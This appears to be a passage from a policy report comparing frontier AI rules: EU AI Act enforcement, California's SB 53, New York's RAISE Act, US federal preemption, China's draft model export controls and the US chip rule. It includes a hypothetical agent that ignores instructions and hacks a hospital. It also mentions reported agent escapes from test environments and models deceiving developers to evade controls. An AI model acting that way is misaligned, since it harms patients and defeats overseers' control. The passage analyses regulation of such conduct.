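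The Commission threatened stronger measures than it took. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Three months later the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December.

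That pace is unsurprising. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, found that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, about as many as METR. Unlike METR, the unit can demand access and back the demand with a fine. But it has to watch dozens of companies, and any decision it makes has to survive an appeal to the EU's courts.

### California's SB 53

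Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as described in the law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. For models near the threshold, coverage can depend on which operations count. Birch, the invented model from the discussion of the Diffusion Rule, used 6 × 10^25 operations in its own training, and BIS would have added those spent on the older model that generated some of its data.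 California's definition doesn't mention such operations, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover Birch, even though its own training used six times the EU's threshold.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights.

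The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be or how good the protection must be. A developer can therefore comply easily by promising little, and takes on more legal risk if it promises more. It can weaken its framework, but must publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The law is stronger on honesty, as it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith.

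When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it says what it removed and why. Staff who work on safety incidents are protected if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. This partly addresses the problem METR and Apollo Research face when a company controls what its employees may tell them.

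Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents, but they face no fine under the penalty clause for failing to do so, because it covers only large developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that they themselves had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it,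 and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, removes the ban on release. Much of what remains copies SB 53 word for word, and the thresholds are the same. The ban would have been hard to enforce because it depended on the developer's own judgment, but it would have given a worried safety team a legal argument against its managers.

New York is stricter in other ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and incident reports are due much sooner. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the law and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

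Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement with that office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer without a current statement may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the law does not let the office reject one because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. The fees could matter more, because the office can charge the companies it supervises for the staff it needs, whereas CAISI depends on funding from Congress.

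| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, for the extra duties | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who seeks or imposes fines | The Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for missing or false filings |
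| Main maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, while California's maximum fine would be less than the company's revenue for half an hour. The state penalties are too small to deter a company that sees a large commercial advantage in breaking the rules, so the state laws probably work mainly through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement.

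### One incident under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco developer called Larch has $5 billion in annual revenue and sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that an agent running on the model ignored its instructions during a software task, broke into the network of a hospital in Lyon and locked staff out of patient records. As a result, a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug, which caused a serious injury. The hospital has since restored its systems.

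California and New York would both treat this as a "critical safety incident", because Larch lost control of a frontier model and a patient was hurt. In the EU it is a serious incident because it harmed the patient's health. The AI Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which Larch has signed, does.

| Law | Who receives the report | Time allowed | Larch's deadline |
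|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Act, under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 February |

If the hospital's systems were still down and patients remained in danger, both state laws would also require Larch to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code would shorten its reporting deadline to two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. It allows ten days to report a death.

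The state reports can be short. Larch has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in plain language and say whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code requires more, including the chain of events and what Larch has done about it. Larch must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

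If the agent broke into the hospital's systems but hurt nobody, Larch would probably not have to report the incident to the states. Their definition requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that leaves its test environment and steals some data may meet none of these conditions. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, though Larch could dispute whether a small theft is "serious".

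This gap is significant because the break-in at Hugging Face was roughly this kind of incident. The states' lawmakers reasonably wanted to avoid a flood of trivial reports, but near misses are often the most useful reports a safety agency gets, which is why aviation regulators collect them. California encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but it has no equivalent provision for near-disasters involving frontier models.

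### Models used only inside the company

Apollo Research's case for embedded assessors rested on the damage a model could do before its release. Both state laws cover that period. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and its framework must cover the risk that a model will evade oversight while the company's own staff use it. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state's own office agrees to it.

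These summaries are confidential, so they do little for the public. But they reach officials without the developer's consent, which METR and Transluce can't guarantee. A summary can still leave out the most alarming evidence, as Anthropic's public risk report did, and neither law lets state officials test the model to check. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to an internal model running entirely on machines in Texas.

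The EU's position is less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the agents' escapes raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that leaves its testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The relevant chapter of the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company could therefore argue that a model it has never placed there is outside the AI Office's authority.

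The Commission can reply that the duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that the Act's exemption for testing doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. The agent ended up on Hugging Face's servers, though the company may not have meant to test it there.

The Commission's argument is good for a model already on sale in Europe, since the provider's duties still apply when its own engineers use the model. It is much weaker for a model that exists only inside the laboratory. If the AI Office loses on that point, the EU will have the largest fines and the widest definition of an incident but little power over the most advanced models until their developers decide to sell them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that Google disclosed a similar escape in September, so the question will probably come up again.

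### Effects on products sold elsewhere

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries. If the EU requires it to test the model for help with biological weapons, it doesn't need to repeat the test for customers in Brazil, and they also benefit if it trains dangerous behaviour out of the model. Security rules work the same way, because a developer that protects its weights from theft in Europe has to protect them from thieves everywhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere because separate versions would cost more.

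The effect is weaker for features a developer can easily vary by country, such as filters, labels or the release date. EU rules can also lead a developer to keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing uncertainty about European regulation. A recall by the Commission would remove a model only from the EU market, so an attacker elsewhere could still use it.

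Documents cross borders more easily, since anyone in the world can read the framework that California makes a company publish. Reporting deadlines also have effects outside the state that sets them. Once Larch has told New York about the hospital within 72 hours, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. New York's office may also pass the report to other government bodies.

Legislatures also copy one another. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank, notes that Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Six months later, New York had adopted most of its wording. Both states also require developers to explain how they use international standards, which gives a European standard some influence there without making it law.

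European demands can also conflict with US export controls. If the AI Office had held its powers in June 2026 and demanded access to Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply, because the office's staff are foreign persons. A European fine for refusing would have punished Anthropic for obeying the US Commerce Department. The AI Act has no special procedure for such conflicts, and the Commission would probably have had to negotiate with the US government.

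### The federal effort to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his complaint about "50 discordant State" standards. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws.

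An executive order can't cancel a state law. The federal government needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to preempt it. A claim that SB 53 burdens trade between states would have to overcome the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, which upheld California's animal welfare standards for pork even though most of the farms were in other states. A free speech claim has better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also makes companies publish statements on a disputed subject, but those statements are about the dangers of their own products, and courts usually give states more room to require that kind of disclosure.

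So far the test case is Colorado's broader AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026.

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review of frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create federal duties for frontier developers and a voluntary testing programme. It would also bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The ban seems aimed at laws like SB 53, but states could argue that it doesn't cover a duty to report incidents, because that regulates what happens after development.

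Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft defines a critical safety incident differently from the state laws and uses a different system of penalties. The effect of preemption would therefore depend on details that sponsors can still change.

The sponsors argue mainly that the risks cross state lines. A model built in California can harm someone in Ohio, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as objecting to protections that depend on a person's address. A federal agency could also compare incident reports with classified intelligence, which a state emergency office can't do, and companies would have one place to report to. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, treats New York's shorter deadline as another unique state standard in a growing patchwork.

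The patchwork of state laws is not yet much of a burden. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifiers, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to file the same report in both states. The complaint about a patchwork would be stronger if ten more states passed laws with different definitions. The Illinois legislature had already sent the governor a frontier AI bill by the time the federal draft came out.

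State lawmakers reply that Congress keeps trying to stop them from regulating AI without regulating it itself. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports their fear of losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects. States can also act faster and learn from each other's mistakes. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict, and New York asks only for a copy of the federal report. The federal government could therefore end most double reporting by writing a strict enough standard, without preempting state laws.

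Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is too sweeping. That seems right while the federal duties are untested. If they turned out to be weak, states would have to wait three years, a long time in this field, to repair them.

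Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a tougher bill, with a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

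Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced their draft when DLA Piper wrote about it in June. Congress had still not regulated AI by mid-November, when Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this might change after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. By then the RAISE Act will be in force, and a federal law that overrides state laws would remove duties that developers are already carrying out.

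## China's draft export controls on large models

While Congress was still debating duties for American developers, China proposed limits on what its own developers may send abroad. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which includes a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that companies could no longer export freely. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the announcement sets no date for adopting the list (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It also requires companies to register exports of those technologies, and this requirement took effect immediately.

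### China's two systems of export law

The draft would add the 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. The two ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added recommendation algorithms, giving the Chinese government a say in the sale.

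China's other system is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and the regulations on dual-use items. It is closer to the American EAR, because it covers goods as well as technology and lets officials name foreign companies that may not receive certain exports. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the Commerce Ministry used these powers to list ten American companies on 22 June 2026.

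Announcement No. 48 relies only on the catalogue, which classes technology as prohibited or restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technology. To export restricted technology, they need a licence, and normally a letter of intent from the authorities before they start substantive negotiations. The draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26, including some in biomedicine and solar power.

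### The registration duty and the Manus sale

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports anything on the draft list. The duty also covers exports that were under way but unfinished on 16 October. It applies in four situations:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
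- The owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry tells the company to register.

The last of these resembles an American is-informed letter, except that so far the company only has to file information and does not need a licence.

Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). They then report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price through a government website. The announcement gives officials no express power to refuse a registration, and it treats all 40 technologies alike. As the announcement is worded, a company could for now register and export a technology that the final catalogue will ban. Few would want to, because they would have to disclose the export to the ministry.

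Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that by 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Registration therefore took them six days at most. This is encouraging for other developers, but the account was arguing that the new rules are painless, and it didn't name the models or describe what officials had asked.

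The registration rule on foreign control would have applied to Meta's deal to buy Manus, which the Chinese government had already stopped by other means. As Rong (2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese news magazine, Manus became famous for its AI agent in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December Meta, an American company, announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

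Investment review worked, but only after the buyer and seller had agreed to a deal. Under the new duty, Manus might have had to register as early as summer 2025, if its agent was advanced enough to be on the list and it assigned the technology to a Singapore company. Officials would then have had about six months' notice before Meta appeared. The duty is weaker against founders who take their engineers abroad and rebuild the product there, since they might formally transfer very little. Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since July, are supposed to deal with companies that move their people and shares abroad.

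### The tests for restricted models

By Rong's account, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute figure is the one BIS chose for the Diffusion Rule. The parameter test seems to use total rather than active parameters. Rong says that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all pass it. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8, which would be implausibly high for active parameters.

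The choice matters because the standard estimate of training compute uses active parameters, so the same model can look large on one test and small on the other. Suppose that three Chinese developers have each trained a closed model without any protected data:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | World rank | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
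| Juniper | 2.4 trillion | 60 billion | 30 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | 25th | Yes, for its parameters |
| Maple | 500 billion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 14th | Yes, for its compute |
| Willow | 300 billion | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 8th | Yes, for its rank |

Training Juniper took about a ninth of the compute threshold (6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25). Its developer would need a licence only because the draft counts total parameters rather than active ones, of which Juniper has 60 billion. The developer could have avoided the control by building a model with 1.9 trillion total parameters, which would probably be almost as good.

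Maple has far fewer parameters than Juniper, but it took eleven times as much computing to train because it uses all its parameters on every token. Few Chinese companies can carry out a training run that large while US controls limit their supply of chips, so the parameter test will probably catch more Chinese models than the compute test.

Willow is small and cheap, and would be restricted only because it performs well. The ranking test is the best of the three in principle, since it measures what a model can do, but it is also the hardest to apply. The spokesperson didn't specify which ranking would be used, and rankings differ. It also matters whether each developer gets one place or several. Anthropic alone had two of the top four models in Artificial Analysis' November ranking, so a list of models would leave less room for Chinese entries than a list of companies. Willow's status could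 also change without any action by its developer. If three American laboratories release better models next month, Willow would fall to 11th and no longer need a licence.

Yuyuan Tantian says the numerical thresholds would spare companies from guessing what regulators want. This is true of the parameter threshold, and of the compute threshold for developers who keep good records. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), a trade-press analysis, similarly finds that companies expanding abroad could face more clearly defined restrictions. But two lawyers who took part in the official consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

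### Agents, protected data and hacking tools

The draft sets separate tests for agents. It would restrict planning technology that can break a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and a 90% success rate on individual steps. It would also restrict systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or that can use 200 or more outside tools, if they meet similar accuracy standards. Agents that meet all of a further set of conditions would also be controlled.

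A 90% success rate per step is less demanding than it sounds. If every step has to work and failures are independent, an agent at that level finishes a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Many current agents probably do better. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A developer that tested its agent on difficult tasks could conclude that it needs no licence, while a competitor with a similar agent and easier tests would have to apply.

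The draft restricts exports of agents that meet the performance standard and prohibits exports of those designed specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The aim is presumably to keep foreigners from studying systems that the Chinese state relies on.

The draft would also control models based on their training data, whatever their size. It would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from China's data security law. Core data is the most sensitive class, covering matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy, and important data is the class below it. If Willow's developer had trained it on important data, it would stay under control even after falling to 11th place. If the developer had used core data, no export licence would be available.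 The draft controls these models because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights can try to extract them.

Two items on hacking would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. These categories fit specialised tools, but general models increasingly have both abilities. The spokesperson did not say whether a strong general model counts as malicious-code technology if it can write an attack. If it does, exporting the best Chinese models would be illegal, which would contradict the ministry's promises about open source. The ban therefore probably covers only purpose-built systems, but the final text should say so.

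### Hosted access, local deployment and open source

According to the spokesperson, the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. A user in Jakarta who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou gets answers but no weights, so no export has taken place. If the Hangzhou company instead installs the model on a customer's servers in Indonesia, the weights leave China and the company needs a licence. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of hosted access in its June letter to Anthropic.

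| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, a website, an app or online software | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
| Runs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | Licence, which can be automatic |
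| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Installs it there after the weights are already public | No control |

It is reasonable to treat hosted access more leniently, because the provider keeps control of the model and earns money from every request, whereas an installed copy can stay in use after relations between the two countries break down. The exemption for lightweight versions fits the principle less well, since some weights leave China, but a model small enough for a phone or laptop is usually much less capable.

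The exemption for hosted access leaves distillation and cyberattacks uncontrolled, but it is narrower than some headlines suggested. The spokesperson exempted hosted access to *restricted* models and did not mention prohibited ones. A company that had trained a model on core data therefore cannot be sure that it could offer the model to foreigners online.

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. Rong puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, below the threshold at 1.6 trillion parameters, but in the global top ten. Requiring an export licence for it would achieve little, because its full weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under terms that let anyone use them. A foreign company could download them without dealing with the Chinese developer. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion does not cover it.

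The exclusion covers only what companies have already released. Future releases would need permission, though Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that they could qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says these companies could essentially export as soon as they file. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards and manufacturing chips abroad.

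Under the draft, a developer that wants to install Juniper for one bank in São Paulo needs an ordinary licence, which officials might refuse. If it releases Juniper openly instead, it can expect automatic approval, and it can then install the model for the bank without any licence. The draft therefore makes open release the easier route for a company that mainly sells support and customisation. Officials could refuse an automatic licence when they suspect that a release is meant to get around the rules, but approval would then no longer be automatic.

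### The ministry's reasons and other readings

The ministry calls the revision routine and says that it isn't aimed at any country. Its main argument is that hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack power grids, military systems or government networks. It also says that the controls are limited, that officials consulted the main companies, and that technology will come off the list once it is no longer advanced. The controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies.

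The security argument explains the items on hacking and protected data much better than it explains the controls on designing AI chips and connecting them in large clusters, or the duty to register a change of ownership. The chip controls and the ownership rule look more like an effort to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. In the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts said the catalogue is partly meant to keep core technologies from leaving China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats the draft as part of China's competition with the United States.

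The timing supports that reading to some extent. Trivium China's July 2026 policy briefing, *China is still mulling model controls*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the Commerce Ministry was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on overseas transfers. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The government chose an option near the lighter end. Yuyuan Tantian's lawyers say the text changed over several months and incorporated many of the companies' suggestions.

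China may also have been preparing for a dangerous model of its own. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a newsletter analysis published before the draft, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would soon match Claude Mythos and asked whether Xi Jinping would license such models, lock them down or let companies release them. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, had predicted in June that China would have a Mythos-level model before the end of the year. Of the three options, the draft is closest to licensing, but its automatic licence would allow a Mythos-level model to be exported almost as easily as a harmless one. Because the draft regulates exports, it does nothing to stop people inside China from misusing a model.

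Yuyuan Tantian contrasts American rules, which sort countries into tiers, with China's approach, which it says regulates the act of exporting and sets objective technical limits. The contrast is fair for the model thresholds, which are the same for every destination. But the ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for shared technology and training, so a country's diplomatic ties with China would still matter.

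Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In July, Xi had called for open source and for "security and controllability" in the same speech. The draft fits Webster's account well. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke gives the most convincing explanation of what the government gains: officials are letting models flow freely for now while making clear that they can stop them. An automatic licence places little burden on a developer today, but it establishes that publishing weights requires the state's permission.

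### The likely effect on open-weight developers

Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, they use free models to win market share, then sell cloud services and support to the companies that build on them. As of August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. A strict ban would damage that business and disappoint the many foreign companies that rely on these models.

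Releases continued after the announcement. Besides the two companies that registered, Z.ai had made the weights of GLM-5.3 public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The final rules would probably add some paperwork and a short delay to ordinary releases. Companies would also have to examine their training data more carefully, because a model that contains important data needs a licence whatever its size.

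The larger effect may come from uncertainty about the next generation of models. A developer can spend a year and a great deal of money on a model it plans to publish, and then learn that officials have stopped issuing automatic licences for models that capable. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing smaller models and offering their best one only as a hosted service, which the draft does not control and which earns more per user. Some companies would have done this without the new rules, so it will be hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

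China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), a guide for businesses published on 2 November, warns that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. A company that has already downloaded an open model can keep using it, because the announcement doesn't apply to earlier releases, but it may not get the next version. The risk is greater for a company that has licensed a closed Chinese model to run on its own servers, since every major upgrade could count as a new export and need another licence.

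## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

On 19 November 2026, a month after China published its draft, the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American officials have no authority over a model that a Beijing company trains, but they can restrict the chips used to train it, because American companies design the best ones and US export law still applies to them after they leave the country.

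A shortage of chips tends to slow a developer rather than stop it. By the earlier estimate, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, so a developer with 5,000 of the same chips would need 580 days. It would also have less computing power for experiments and serving customers. It can make up some of the difference with better training methods, Chinese chips or distillation from a stronger model.

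### From the first chip controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions a year later. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. In December 2024, it added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

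The controls rely on total processing performance (TPP), the measure behind the Diffusion Rule's country caps:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length gives its total processing performance (TPP), 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long but which the chip processes half as fast. Exporters generally need a licence to send China a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

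In January 2026 BIS nevertheless made the H200 easier to sell to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 limits | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 | |
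| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The TPP limit is only just above the MI325X's TPP, which suggests that officials chose the chips first and then set the limits. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds both limits.

An exporter has to show that American customers won't wait longer for the same product, and it may ship at most half as many units to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users, and the application must list the remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

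The case for the policy is that American companies earn money from older chips while China stays a generation behind. But a developer with enough older chips can still train a frontier model, and the 29,000 chips in the estimate above could all be H200s.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company was therefore less likely to get H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia than for one in Hangzhou. If it rented the chips from a Malaysian operator instead, the rental needed no licence.

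### What the end-use control covers

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the freedom to rent chips abroad to the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which BIS treated cloud computing as outside the EAR. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it. BIS requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips, and it treats the rental as their end use. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, incorrectly describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Because the EAR have long restricted goods on the basis of their end use, the rule is on firmer legal ground than the June order against Anthropic, in which Commerce treated use of a hosted model as an export in itself.

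An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects exporters and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. It will review licence applications case by case.

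Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or 334 B200s in 42 eight-chip servers. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 760 H200s, so the threshold is far below what frontier training needs. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main subject.

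BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work and copy data as a single system. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would hardly help with training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering customers' questions. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis similarly expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their finished models overseas. BIS is less clear about how the threshold applies to an operator with many small Chinese customers, because it refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity", so a cautious operator would count those customers together.

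The control doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. BIS considers these a lesser threat to national security. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies a lot of disruption, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train AI models. If Alibaba, which runs online shops and develops the Qwen models, moved rented chips from recommendations to training, the operator would need a licence but might see only that the chips were in use.

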